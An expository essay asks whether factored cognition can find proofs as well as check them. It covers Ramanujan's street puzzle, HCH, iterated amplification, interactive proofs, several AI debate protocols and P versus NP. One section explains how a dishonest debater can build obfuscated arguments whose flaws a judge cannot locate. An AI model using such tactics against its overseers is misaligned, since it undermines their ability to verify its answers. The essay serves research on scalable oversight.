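# Finding proofs versus checking them: a limit on factored cognition?

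## What is factored cognition, and why are proofs a test of it?

Factored cognition is the hypothesis that people can divide complex thinking into small, meaningful pieces and give each piece to a worker who shares no memory with the others. The idea comes from AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, and it underlies several plans for supervising machines that are more capable than their supervisors. Mathematical proof is a good test of the hypothesis because a reader can check a written proof almost one line at a time, but mathematicians often describe finding a proof as something that happened all at once in one person's mind.

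### Ramanujan's street

A small puzzle shows the contrast. A street has n houses, numbered 1 to n in order, where n is between 50 and 500. The numbers to the left of house x have the same sum as the numbers to its right. What is x?

According to Quanta Magazine's *Three Puzzles Inspired by Ramanujan* (2016), The Strand Magazine printed the puzzle in 1914. P. C. Mahalanobis, then a student at Cambridge and later a statistician, saw it while visiting the mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan, who was cooking. Mahalanobis solved it in a few minutes by trial and error, then read the question aloud. Ramanujan, still stirring the pan, dictated a continued fraction, which is a fraction whose denominator contains another fraction, and so on. It gave every solution, for streets of any length. When Mahalanobis asked how he had done it, Ramanujan said he had recognised at once that the solution must be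 a continued fraction. He then wondered which one, "and the answer just came to me."

The algebra is short. The numbers to the left of house x total x(x−1)/2, and those to its right total n(n+1)/2 − x(x+1)/2. Setting the two equal gives

x² = n(n+1)/2.

Anyone given the answer n = 288, x = 204 can check it in one line, since 204² and 288 × 289/2 both equal 41,616. Someone who knows no better method for finding it can try each n from 50 to 500 and see whether n(n+1)/2 is a perfect square. That takes at most 451 trials, and counting up from 50 reaches the answer on the 239th.

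Waldschmidt (2022) gives the quicker method in *On the Ramanujan street puzzle of Prasanta Chandra Mahalanobis*. Substituting p = 2n + 1 and q = 2x turns the condition into p² − 2q² = 1. This is a case of Pell's equation, which the Indian mathematician Brahmagupta was already studying in 628. Its solutions come from the continued fraction of the square root of 2, which is 1 + 1/(2 + 1/(2 + …)). Cutting that expression off after one term, two terms and so on gives 1/1, 3/2, 7/5, 17/12, 41/29, 99/70, 239/169, 577/408. Every second fraction, starting with 3/2, gives a solution p/q. The last one, 577/408, gives n = 288 and x = 204.

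Which fraction Ramanujan dictated is uncertain. John Butcher, in *On Ramanujan, continued fractions and an interesting street number*, guesses that he had a different one in mind, 3 − 1/(6 − 1/(6 − …)). Cutting it off in the same way gives 3/1, 17/6, 99/35 and 577/204, whose denominators are the house numbers. Both fractions lead to the same rule, that each house number is six times the previous one minus the one before that. The infinite sequence begins 1, 6, 35, 204, 1,189.

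### Workers who see only a piece

Could many people who each think about the street only briefly have come up with that rule? Ought, a non-profit, took up the general form of this question in 2018. *Factored Cognition* starts from the questions that a person can answer in 15 minutes with a computer. It then supposes that this person can delegate up to 100 tasks to copies of themselves, who are just as able and also have 15 minutes each, but run so fast that their answers come back immediately. Ought calls this a one-step amplification. If each copy can call on 100 copies of its own, there are 10,101 sessions and about 2,500 hours of thought in total, more than a working year, although nobody thinks for more than 15 minutes.

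Continuing the pattern without limit gives HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". Alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed it as a precise stand-in for a person's considered judgment. In HCH, a person answers a question by asking subquestions of copies of the same arrangement, and the person in each copy can do the same. Nobody could run the resulting tree, because it grows exponentially with its depth.

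Iterated amplification is a training scheme that aims to approximate factored cognition. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, describe a human H who works with several copies of a question-answering model X. H chooses subquestions, X answers each one, and H composes the final answer. This amplification step makes the question-answerer stronger because it can put subquestions to copies of itself. In the distillation step, engineers train one fast model to reproduce the answers of the slow amplified system. The fast model then replaces X, so the next round starts with a stronger model. The scheme is attractive for alignment because a human's way of dividing questions and combining answers defines the goal throughout, even on tasks too large for any person to demonstrate or judge, such as designing a city's transit system.

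The scheme assumes that a human coordinating several copies of X can do better than one copy alone. Christiano and colleagues point out that the margin can be small: if ten copies together do only 10% better than one, training can still improve X. They tested the method on five algorithmic tasks, including finding the shortest path through a network, and the model learned them almost as fast as one trained directly on the correct answers. But they had hand-coded the decompositions. As they acknowledge, the experiments did not test whether people can decompose interesting real-world problems.

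Ought wanted to study this. Each question opens a workspace where one worker can make notes on a scratchpad, ask subquestions or reply. The worker divides a budget among the subquestions, and each one opens a new workspace with a different worker. Workers exchange only questions and answers. The work inside one workspace is a context-limited subtask, in which the worker sees only a short question and the answers to their own subquestions, and has perhaps 15 minutes. The sessions are short and isolated so that workers have to put their understanding into writing. Someone who works on a problem for a month develops an understanding that they never write down, and a machine that learns from the written record can't copy it.

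Taken literally, the rules would leave workers without information they need. A short question about why a novel's hero crashed the car cannot include the whole novel. So workers may pass pointers, which are brief references to large bodies of data that the next worker can open a part at a time. With pointers, people who follow the rules can carry out any computer program, since they can act as the interpreter of a programming language, one instruction per workspace. Ought concluded that if the framework fails on some problem, it must be because it cannot come up with the program that solves it by putting short tasks together, not because it cannot run that program.

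Ramanujan's street problem fits the description because the difficulty is in thinking of the rule, but running it is trivial. One worker receives 1 and 6 and computes 6 × 6 − 1 = 35, and the next computes 6 × 35 − 6 = 204. Neither needs to know that the problem involves a street.

Ought also suggested that a worker need not rely on whatever division of the problem occurs to them. They can first ask "What approach should we take?" and then pass the reply to another worker to carry out. A larger budget for the first question can completely change the resulting method. It remains open whether such a discussion, also split into 15-minute pieces, can produce an idea that would not have occurred to any of its participants.

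To find out, Ought picked challenge problems that seemed especially likely to break the method. Some were tricky puzzles in mathematics or programming, of the kind that people give up on at night and solve the next day. The question was whether a group could solve one if no member spent more than 15 minutes on it. Others were exercises from halfway through a mathematics textbook. Readers who reach such an exercise have usually solved dozens of easier ones and picked up concepts and habits on the way. Ought had no clear account of how to replace this gradual learning with something explicit for workers who open the book at that page.

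### Zhu's challenge

Christiano had suggested that HCH might be "ascription universal", which means roughly that HCH can come to know whatever one can reasonably say a computation knows. No machine could then hold a secret advantage over an overseer built on HCH. In *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?*, Alex Zhu (2019) applied the objection to an AI theorem-prover that reasons the way Ramanujan did. Zhu granted that explicit verbal breakdowns of reasoning are good enough to verify Ramanujan's results, but asked why they should reproduce the intuitions that generated those results.

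Others shared Zhu's worry. In *Intuition*, Rafael Harth quotes the alignment researcher Rohin Shah, who gives the example of geniuses like Ramanujan as a key intuition against factored cognition. Harth also points out that HCH never eliminates intuition. At every node, a person uses the answers to the subquestions to solve a problem, and that step is not broken down any further. The dispute is therefore about whether many small steps of intuition can add up to a large one.

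Some readers thought the example was overblown. A commenter on Zhu's post argued that an experienced mathematician could see the reduction to Pell's equation within a minute, and that the association with continued fractions is standard and would come almost instantly to someone who had worked with them as much as Ramanujan had. Bruce Berndt, a mathematician who spent decades proving the theorems in Ramanujan's notebooks, takes a similar view. He told Hema Vijay of The Hindu that he thinks every theorem was "worked out, and not devised in a flash".

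This explanation of the flash is persuasive, but it shifts the difficulty to the training that came before. The commenter's experienced mathematician needs only a minute because of hundreds or thousands of hours of earlier work. A tree with a number theorist at every node would solve the street puzzle easily, since each worker would already have that training. Factored cognition is harder when no worker has the relevant training, because the tree must then do the learning as well, in pieces. The mid-textbook exercise presents the same difficulty, which doesn't depend on anything mysterious about Ramanujan.

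As evidence about verification, Zhu's post notes that later mathematicians have verified most of Ramanujan's claims. But Ramanujan mostly left statements without full proofs, and Berndt spent decades finding proofs for them, which is different work from confirming each step of a finished proof. Ramanujan's case therefore involves three activities: thinking of a statement worth proving, finding a proof of it, and checking the written proof. Only the checking is plainly easy to divide.

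Another commenter on the post thought that HCH could perhaps work out how such a theorem-prover operates and then reason in the same way, but doubted that it could do so quickly. Understanding an opaque algorithm might take a budget that grows faster than any polynomial in the prover's own. This reply accepts that the work can be divided but objects to the size of the budget it might need.

### Cost and divisibility

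People often conflate two claims about finding and checking. The first is that finding a solution takes more work than checking it, which is what most computer scientists believe about the classes P and NP. The second is that checking can be split into context-limited subtasks and finding cannot. The first claim does not imply the second.

Blind search is the counterexample, because it can be divided among workers who don't need to see the whole problem or hear from each other. If each of 451 workers takes a different value of n and checks whether n(n+1)/2 is a square, one of them will report 288. Proofs can be found the same way, with each worker testing whether one string of symbols is a valid proof of the theorem. This work divides perfectly, but no one will ever carry it out, since there are about 10^1699 possible strings for proofs of 1,000 characters in an alphabet of 50 symbols. In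 *Weak HCH accesses EXP*, Hubinger (2020) generalises the point, arguing that under idealised assumptions even a basic version of HCH can solve every problem that a computer can solve in exponential time, including exhaustive search for a proof of moderate length.

A problem that one person solves quickly may not divide into parts that others can solve separately. Ramanujan found his answer in a moment at the stove, but it is unclear whether a tree of strangers, each working on one piece of the problem, could have reached it by any method better than trial and error.

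Christiano and colleagues note that the copies of X can also work in sequence, each starting when the last has finished, so a long chain of dependent steps is no obstacle. The important limit is how much any one worker has to take in. They acknowledge that cutting an interesting problem into pieces and solving them separately can be much less efficient than considering it whole. They hope the distilled model will learn shortcuts of its own, so that nobody has to run the full tree.

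An argument against factored cognition therefore has to be about cost and divisibility jointly. It has to show that the savings insight brings disappear when the work is divided, and that nothing else brings them back. Stated in full, it runs:

1. Schemes such as iterated amplification must produce answers, and cannot rely on someone else to supply answers for them to check.
2. Checking a written proof divides into context-limited subtasks.
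3. Finding a proof by unguided search costs vastly more than checking it, because the number of candidates grows exponentially with the proof's length.
4. Mathematicians escape most of this cost through intuition, which tells them which few candidates deserve attention.
5. Context-limited workers cannot reproduce that intuition, either because nobody can put it into words or because it grows only through long experience in one mind.
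6. No substitute makes up for the loss, whether it is mass guessing against a cheap checker, repeated rounds of training, or a separate intuitive system that proposes ideas for the divided process to judge.

If all six premises hold, factored cognition can confirm proofs that it could never have found, and an AI system that finds them by intuition will remain better at finding proofs than any overseer built on factored cognition alone.

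## Can the checking of a proof be divided into small pieces?

A formal proof divides very well because a reader can check its lines a few at a time. *Can AI truly prove anything?* (Nesterov, 2026) restates David Hilbert's definition from about a century ago, in which a proof is a sequence of formal statements ending with the theorem. Each statement is either an axiom or follows from two earlier ones, a statement A and the statement that A implies the new line.

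A worker who checks one line therefore needs to see at most three lines, the one being checked and the two that support it. If the proof's author notes which earlier lines each step uses, this is a context-limited subtask that takes seconds. The worker doesn't need to know what the theorem is or what the other workers found. A million-line proof takes a million of these checks, which can be done in any order. Programs such as Lean do this kind of checking mechanically.

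Proofs in journals are harder to divide. Nesterov knows of no mathematician who tried to submit an article written strictly in Hilbert's system. A published proof leaves out steps that an expert can fill in, so a worker may need years of training to check one of its lines. Dividing the work also doesn't reduce the total, because one bad line can ruin the whole proof and somebody has to check every line. Complexity theorists have found ways for a checker who can ask questions to do far less work.

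### Questioning a prover

In an interactive proof, a weak verifier questions a powerful prover and does not trust the replies. Lecture slides from Georgetown University explain that the prover solves the problem and tells the verifier the answer, and then the two discuss it. The proof system must be complete, meaning that an honest prover can convince the verifier of a true answer. It must also be sound, meaning that the verifier catches a lying prover with high probability, however much computing power the prover has.

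The sum-check protocol, from the early 1990s, lets a verifier confirm a sum without adding it up. For example, the statement "x₁ or x₂", where each variable is 0 for false or 1 for true, can be written as x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂, which equals 1 when the statement is true and 0 when it is false. Its values for the four combinations of 0 and 1 are 0, 1, 1 and 1, so they sum to 3, the number of ways to make the statement true. Suppose the prover claims this total and the verifier does not want to try all four combinations.

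The prover leaves the first variable open, adds up the expression over the two values of x₂, and sends the result, X₁ + 1. The verifier evaluates it at 0 and 1 and gets 1 + 2 = 3, as claimed. But the prover could have made up a polynomial that gives this total. So the verifier picks a random number, say 5, and computes 5 + 1 = 6. If the polynomial is correct, the original expression with x₁ = 5 must sum to 6 over the two values of x₂.

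Now the prover sends 5 − 4X₂. Its values at 0 and 1 add up to 5 + 1 = 6, as expected. The verifier picks another random number, say 2, and computes 5 − 8 = −3. No variables are left, so the verifier can put 5 and 2 into the original expression and get 5 + 2 − 10 = −3. The numbers agree, so the verifier accepts.

Suppose instead that the prover claims a total of 4. The true polynomial, X₁ + 1, would fail the first test because its values at 0 and 1 add up to 3, so the prover needs another one whose values add up to 4, such as 2X₁ + 1. Two different straight lines cross at most once, and these two cross at 0. If the verifier picks 5, the false polynomial gives 11 and the true one gives 6, so the prover has to defend a new false claim. The prover can pass the next test by sending 5 + X₂, since 5 + 6 = 11. But when the verifier picks 2, this polynomial gives 7 and the original expression gives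 −3, so the verifier rejects.

The liar escapes only if the verifier happens to pick a point where the false polynomial and the true one agree. To make this unlikely, the verifier picks from a large finite field, a number system of fixed size such as the remainders left on division by a large prime. In this example there is at most one such point per round, so with a field of about a million elements the liar escapes at most about twice in a million attempts. In general, the chance of escape is at most the number of variables times the highest power of any variable, divided by the size of the field. Garvía Bosshard, Bootle and Sprenger (2024), in *Formal Verification of the Sumcheck Protocol*, used the proof assistant Isabelle to check a slightly looser version of this bound, because published analyses of such proof systems often contain errors and a flaw in one system affected the cryptocurrency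 Zcash.

As the formula grows, the verifier's work grows far more slowly than the number of terms in the sum. With 100 variables the sum has 2¹⁰⁰ terms, about 10³⁰, but the verifier needs only 100 rounds and one evaluation of the expression. Each round is also a context-limited subtask, because whoever checks it needs only the expected number and the polynomial the prover just sent. The prover still has to do the large computation, and Georgetown University's *Lecture 3* puts its running time at roughly 2 to the power of the number of variables.

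The cryptographer Adi Shamir extended this method to prove that IP = PSPACE. IP is the class of questions that a fast verifier can settle by questioning a prover. PSPACE is the class that a computer can settle using memory polynomial in the length of the question, even if it takes exponentially long. So if a computer with modest memory could eventually work out an answer, a fast verifier can check that answer by questioning a prover.

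The PCP theorem does something similar for written proofs. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) explain in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that the solution to any problem whose solutions are quick to check can be efficiently re-encoded so that reading just three randomly chosen bits gives a meaningful test. Sampling an ordinary proof this way would not work, because if one line in a million is bad, three random lines will almost certainly miss it. The encoding spreads any error through the whole text, so a random reading has a fair chance of finding it, and repeated readings make detection nearly certain.

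Both theorems require a task with an exact mathematical definition. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that the theorems become false once the computation may consult a black box, which answers questions without revealing how. Human judgement is such a black box. The verifier in the example could replace a truth value with 5 because the statement was also a polynomial. It can't do the same with human judgement, because a lawyer can't assess whether a contract is sound when one of its clauses has been replaced with the number 5.

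### Debate

Debate replaces the algebra with a second prover. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed training two AI systems against each other. Each system answers a question, then the two take turns making short statements, and a human decides which gave the most true and useful information.

One of their examples is counting primes. In a small case, Alice claims that there are seven primes below 16, when there are six. She has to split her claim, so she says that four are below 8 and three are from 8 to 15. Bob knows that the second count is wrong and points to it. Alice then claims one prime from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15, and Bob points to 12–15. She claims one in 12–13 and one in 14–15, and Bob points to 14–15. Alice now has to say which of the two numbers is prime, and she picks 15. The judge sees that 15 = 3 × 5, so Alice loses. For the numbers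 below 2¹⁰⁰, the same debate takes 100 splits, and the judge only has to check that the counts add up and test whether one number is prime.

A debate follows one path through a tree of arguments, whereas HCH visits all the branches. One path is enough because Bob chooses it, and he would choose a branch with an error if there were one. Irving and colleagues proved that, with perfect play on both sides and a polynomial number of turns, a polynomial-time judge can settle any question in PSPACE. A judge who can only check what a single system presents is limited to NP, the class of problems with quickly checkable certificates.

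Irving and colleagues call these results analogies. The proposal depends on their claim that in debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which they treat as a question for experiment. In their small experiment, the judge was a program that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. Its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when two agents competed to convince it.

The judge in a debate may need to read very little of it. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) shows that for anything debate can efficiently decide, the judge only has to read a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the question's length. One debater, Alice, writes down the result of every elementary step in a computation, and the other, Bob, names one step that he says is wrong. With about a million steps, the judge reads 20 bits to learn which step Bob means and three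 more to check it. The judge can read so little because Bob has read everything, and the theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power.

### Flaws that nobody can locate

Bob's power matters even in the small example, since he could point to the correct half only because he knew how many primes it contained. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported that when human debaters lacked this kind of knowledge, a dishonest debater could often build an argument that both sides knew was wrong, but in which neither could find the error. It called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

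Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a number 2,048 bits long. Fast tests can prove that such a number is composite without revealing any of its factors. The dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X, and therefore no prime factors. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but can't reliably say which without knowing where the factors are. Anyone who could do so at every further split could factor the number. So the honest debater can only say that there is a mistake somewhere, and the dishonest debater can say the same about the honest proof.

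Barnes and Christiano doubt that this particular trick would fool a judge for long, since factoring is visibly harder than proving that a primality test works. They were more troubled by debates on physics questions about icebergs, a circular train track and a ball on a string, where the dishonest debater used a general method. The debater picks a subclaim that sounds relevant, would probably be true if the debater's answer was right, and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater argues that the subclaim supports the answer, then defends the subclaim in the same way. After many repetitions, the debater is either defending something true or has accumulated enough plausible falsehoods to support almost any conclusion.

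Nobody found an easy way to locate the flaws in these arguments without looking at every step. Honest arguments looked similar. They were also long, and a mistake in any of many steps could undermine them. Two honest arguments had around 30 steps each, with less than half of the tree written out. To side with the honest debater, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a single step, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable.

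The cause they suggest is relevant to Ramanujan. An expert may know an answer through concepts they trust from long experience. An argument that a layperson could follow step by step can have a completely different structure, and the expert's concepts may not help find a mistake in it.

This is the main objection to the premise that checking a proof divides into context-limited subtasks, but it barely weakens that premise when the proof is formal and written out in full. A team that checks every line will find any invalid one without guessing where it is. The objection matters when an argument is too long to write out or read, so the checkers have to choose where to look. If one step in a million is wrong, a thousand random checks have about a one in a thousand chance of finding it.

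Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate can be trusted only on arguments where random searching would expose a flaw. Such an argument is either small compared with the computation available or robust, meaning that it fails only if many steps are wrong. In terms of complexity theory, limiting the debaters' power reduces what the judge can decide from PSPACE to MA, roughly the class of questions with a short proof that a verifier can check using random choices. They think the problem might also be an important limit on iterated amplification.

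### Debaters with limited power

One reply to obfuscation is to make Alice write everything down. In doubly-efficient debate (Brown-Cohen et al., 2023), she carries out a computation of T steps, including every point where it uses human judgement, and produces the complete transcript. Bob names one step that he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. Obfuscation no longer helps Alice, because Bob can find an error by working through the transcript in about the time she took to write it.

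They proved that any computation of T steps can be settled this way, with honest debaters doing work proportional to T log T. The human judge answers a constant number of questions however large T is, and the honest side wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The protocol needs cross-examination, which means questioning separate copies of a debater that cannot communicate with each other.

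Human judges also disagree, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues extended the result to answers that vary at random. The extension requires that small shifts in people's answers cannot change the outcome much, and the number of questions people must answer grows with the square of the outcome's sensitivity to those shifts. Their example is a review of whether caffeine helps students learn. If Alice leaves out a study and says there is a 75% chance that a person would find it clearly flawed, Bob can challenge that estimate, and the judge polls human raters about that study only.

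For this to work, Alice must be able to write a complete transcript that a patient human could check from beginning to end. The transcript can still be long even if its length has a polynomial bound. A calculation that a powerful model does quickly could take far too many steps to write out in terms that people can judge.

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues tried to do without the complete transcript. Alice divides her claim into subclaims, and Bob estimates the probability that each one is true. He doesn't have to say which of them is false. Alice then picks a subclaim, says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low, and earns a reward if she is right. The debate continues on that subclaim.

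Suppose Alice has divided a false claim into ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each subclaim a 10% chance of being false. Whichever one Alice picks is probably true, so his estimate is off by only 0.1. If she does the same in the next round, his estimate is off by at most 0.01. Her reward shrinks with his error, because Alice is now the one who has to know where the flaw is.

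The guarantee for an honest Alice requires that she can correctly answer every subquestion in her own decomposition and that the decomposition is stable. A decomposition is ρ-stable if the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε whenever each subanswer is wrong with probability at most ε. When both conditions hold on nearly all questions, and training reaches an equilibrium in which Bob responds as well as he can to Alice's strategy, Alice answers correctly on all but a small fraction of questions. If the conditions fail, Bob can still defeat false arguments on average with somewhat more computation than Alice uses, but true arguments can lose too. Bob's extra computation grows exponentially with the number of subclaims per step, so Alice has to divide her claim into only a few at a time.

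In a revision dated July 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues disclose that the main theorem of an earlier preprint contained an error caused by its definition of stability. Three of them found and fixed it.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) gives a simpler protocol for the same stable problems. Alice divides her claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob can either show that the conclusion is too sensitive to small errors, in which case Alice loses, or pick a subclaim at random and continue the debate there. Suppose a claim counts as true if a majority of published papers support it, and Alice reports that two thirds do. If the claim is actually false, she must have misreported at least a sixth of all the papers, so when Bob picks one of her supporting papers at random, he has at least a 1 in 4 chance of finding a lie. If she instead reports that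 50 papers out of 99 support it, one misreported paper could reverse the result, and Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it. Under the new protocol, he can object that the result is too close.

This protocol works on each individual question, whereas the prover-estimator guarantee holds only on average, and honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. For an argument d levels deep, it has to run about ρᵈ times, up to a logarithmic factor. Two-thirds support gives ρ = 4, so the number of runs grows as 4ᵈ, while the work of reading the whole tree grows as 99ᵈ. Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol that treats human judgement as a black box can do essentially better.

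A mathematical proof is the worst case for this approach because its conclusion depends on every step. If each of q steps has probability ε of being wrong, and no two are ever wrong together, the conclusion fails with probability qε. So ρ equals q, and ρᵈ is the size of the entire tree. Stable debate saves no work on a proof like this, although it may save a great deal on a medical or legal question where much of the evidence overlaps.

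Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, found a similar limit by a different approach. They object that debate assumes two equally able models, one of them truthful, which may not be realistic. Their protocols need only one prover, even when the computation consults human judgement, provided that a small fraction of wrong judgements would not change the result. The verifier can then check a sample of the judgements. They cite a proof that no such method works for every computation, because if the result depends on every judgement, the verifier must check them all. They suggest adding redundancy, for example by asking several people the same question and taking the majority answer.

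So checking a proof can be divided into small pieces, and the human judge may need to look at only one of them. But unless the proof is formal enough for the algebraic methods, another reader still has to go through the rest.

### Where the answer comes from

All of these protocols start with a prover who has the answer or the power to compute it. In sum-check, the prover adds up exponentially many terms before the first message. Irving and colleagues give Alice and Bob unlimited computing power. Prover-estimator debate requires an honest Alice to know the answer to every subquestion she raises. In one version of doubly-efficient debate, Alice must propose and defend her own solution, which is closer to what a mathematician does. But the bound on her running time applies only once she has been given the solution, so it doesn't include the search for it.

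This is a reasonable assumption for debate, where a trained model supplies the answers and the debate only has to reward the correct ones. But a tree of context-limited workers has to choose its subquestions before any of them knows the answer. For example, in Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes, a debater who knows the proof can begin by claiming that, from any finite list of primes, one can construct a number with a prime factor missing from the list. The construction is to multiply the primes together and add 1, and a worker can check that it works in a minute. A worker who has never seen the proof would first have to think of asking whether such a construction exists.

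## What does P versus NP say about creating and appreciating?

Computer scientists have an exact way to ask how much harder it is to find a proof than to check one. One example is the problem of deciding whether a given mathematical statement has a formal proof of at most n symbols. If someone supplies such a proof, a computer can check it in a number of steps that grows only as a fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. Without a proof, the obvious method is to try every string of up to n symbols, and the number of strings grows exponentially with n.

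NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time. Here the certificate is the proof. "No" answers need no certificate, and nobody knows a quick way to show that a statement lacks a 1,000-symbol proof. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time without a certificate. Every problem in P is therefore also in NP. P versus NP is the open question of whether every problem in NP is also in P.

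### Gödel's letter

The logician Kurt Gödel described almost exactly this problem in a letter to the mathematician John von Neumann on 20 March 1956. Gödel (1956), in *Kurt Gödel to John von Neumann*, imagines a machine that decides whether a formula of first-order logic has a proof of length n. He defines φ(n) as the number of steps the machine needs for the formula that takes longest, and asks how fast φ(n) grows for the best possible machine.

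φ(n) must grow at least as fast as kn, for some constant k. Gödel thought that if a machine achieved a φ(n) of about kn, or even kn², machines could entirely replace mathematicians' thinking on yes-or-no questions, apart from the choice of axioms. Logicians already knew that no program can decide for every formula whether it has a proof of any length. But one could choose n so large that, if the machine found no proof, there would be no point in thinking about the problem further.

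Gödel considered such a machine entirely possible, though most computer scientists now believe that none exists. In an alphabet of 32 symbols, each symbol carries 5 bits, so there are 2^5000 strings of 1,000 symbols, or about 10^1505. Gödel's machine would replace N trials with about log N or (log N)² steps. If N is 2^5000, its base-2 logarithm is 5,000, so the machine would need about 5,000 or 25 million steps. Gödel pointed out that mathematicians had found savings this large in other finite problems, and he wondered whether the same was possible for testing whether a number is prime. Manindra Agrawal, Neeraj Kayal and Nitin Saxena showed that it was when they found a polynomial-time test in 2002.

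Gödel's letter went unnoticed among von Neumann's papers for three decades. Peter Clote and Jan Krajíček, who published a translation of it, report that Gerhard Heise brought it to the attention of Gödel's editors in May 1988. Urquhart (2014), in *Von Neumann, Gödel and Complexity Theory*, writes that one of the letter's questions can be seen as the first formulation of P versus NP. By 1988, computer scientists had long since arrived at the question independently.

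### Why one problem can stand for all of them

That route began with Stephen Cook's *The Complexity of Theorem-Proving Procedures* (1971), which proved that every problem in NP reduces to deciding whether a logical formula is a tautology, meaning that it is true whatever truth values its variables take. "Reduces" means that anyone with a device that instantly recognized tautologies could solve the original problem in polynomial time. Textbooks usually state the theorem using satisfiability (SAT), the problem of deciding whether some choice of truth values makes a formula true. The two problems are closely linked because a formula is satisfiable exactly when its negation is not a tautology.

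In the translation of the proof problem, some variables of the formula represent the symbols of the unknown proof, and others represent the contents of the checker's memory at each step of its run. The formula requires each step to follow from the one before and the last step to accept. Any truth values that satisfy it therefore spell out a valid proof and a record of a successful check. The formula is only polynomially longer than the proof.

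The translation also works in reverse. If some truth values satisfy a formula, listing them and evaluating the formula gives a short proof that it is satisfiable. So a fast method for finding short proofs would solve SAT quickly, and therefore every problem in NP. Computer scientists call a problem in NP with this property NP-complete, and they know of thousands.

Packing suitcases into the trunk of a car is another NP-complete problem. *Knowledge, Creativity and P versus NP* (Wigderson, 2009) uses it to show how surprising NP-completeness is. A fast packing method would also let us prove Fermat's Last Theorem. We would translate the theorem into a list of suitcase sizes, pack the trunk, and translate the arrangement back into a proof. Wigderson adds that if no packing exists, the claim is false. Strictly, it would only follow that the claim has no proof within the chosen length.

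### If everyone who could follow a proof were Gauss

Wigderson, a complexity theorist, presents P versus NP as the mathematical form of the question "Can creativity be automated?" He thinks that for many of the questions people seriously study, they expect to recognise a solution efficiently when they see one. Mathematicians took a couple of years to verify Andrew Wiles's 200-page proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Wigderson estimates that a simple program could have checked it in a second if Wiles had written it out formally, in perhaps 20,000 pages.

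He extends this to science and engineering. Physicists at the Large Hadron Collider turned their sense of what counts as new into an efficient test by writing programs to decide which few of the billions of particle collisions per second were worth recording. Engineers test a new phone against its specifications. If P = NP, every such test would come with a fast method for producing something that passes it. One such method would be a short program that finds a proof of any given length whenever one exists.

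In *Reasons to believe*, the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson uses the same idea to argue that P and NP differ. If they were equal, creative leaps would have no special value. Everyone who could appreciate a symphony would be Mozart, and "everyone who could follow a step-by-step argument would be Gauss". He also gives a Darwinian version of the argument, asking why evolution hasn't already exploited such a shortcut if the universe allows it.

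Wigderson regards the brain as an efficient computing device, so any problem that a brain has solved was efficiently solvable. On his account, Ramanujan is therefore not an example of the gap between P and NP. P versus NP concerns what Wigderson calls universal creativity, the ability to solve every problem whose solutions are easy to recognise, which no mathematician has.

The question also gives no reason to favour a single mind over a divided one. Ought's workers can carry out any computer program by passing pointers, so if P = NP they could run the fast proof-finder without insight. If P ≠ NP, and brains are no more powerful than efficient computers, then neither a genius nor a tree of workers with a polynomial budget can find short proofs for every statement that has one. The argument about factored cognition concerns statements that a genius can prove but the tree perhaps cannot.

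### Spelling out a proof one bit at a time

Gödel's machine only answers yes or no, but anyone who had one could use it to write proofs. Suppose a statement has a proof of exactly 1,000 symbols in the 32-symbol alphabet, or 5,000 bits. The user first asks whether any valid proof of this length starts with 0, then writes down 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. The next question is whether any valid proof starts with that bit followed by a 0, and so on. After 5,000 questions, the user has written out the whole proof.

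Complexity theorists call this a search-to-decision reduction. If a machine could answer each question in n² (here, a million) steps, finding the complete proof would take 5 billion steps, which an ordinary computer could do in a few seconds.

It is also a real decomposition of finding a proof. Each question fits into a short message containing the statement and the bits found so far. The coordinator needs no mathematical talent, and a worker who answers question 3,000 doesn't have to know why anyone chose the earlier bits. The division meets nearly every standard of factored cognition, but nobody can answer the questions in 15 minutes.

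The first question is almost as hard as the original problem. A worker who answers it by exhaustive search has to try 2^4999 strings. The second question takes 2^4998 trials, the third 2^4997, and so on, for a total of about 2^5000, the original number of strings. If each worker instead divided their question further, by asking one colleague about proofs that continue with 0 and another about proofs that continue with 1, the tree would end in 2^5000 workers who each check one string.

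Better guesses could avoid this work, but they would have to be very accurate. If workers answered each question correctly 99% of the time, independently, the chance of getting through 5,000 questions without an error would be about 1 in 10²². At 99.99% it would be about 61%. Much of what people mean by mathematical intuition is the ability to tell from the first few lines of an attempted proof whether it can be completed. After the reduction, workers still need that ability to answer the subquestions.

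### Worst cases and ordinary theorems

Gödel defined φ(n) by the worst formula of each length, and P versus NP is also about worst cases. If P ≠ NP, every fast method fails on some inputs, but those inputs might be rare or uninteresting. Wigderson notes that packing a trunk may usually be easy and only rarely require trying almost every arrangement.

In 1995 Russell Impagliazzo, another complexity theorist, described five worlds we might live in, given what is known. He imagined Gauss's schoolteacher trying to embarrass the young Gauss with a question that Gauss can't answer but whose correct answer the class could recognise. Some of the worlds differ in whether they have one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Multiplication is the standard candidate. Working out that 23 × 67 = 1,541 takes a moment, but no known method can recover the factors of a thousand-digit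 number on ordinary computers.

| World | What is true there | Can the teacher embarrass Gauss? |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | P = NP, or something almost as useful | No. Gauss can turn any way of checking answers into a way of finding them |
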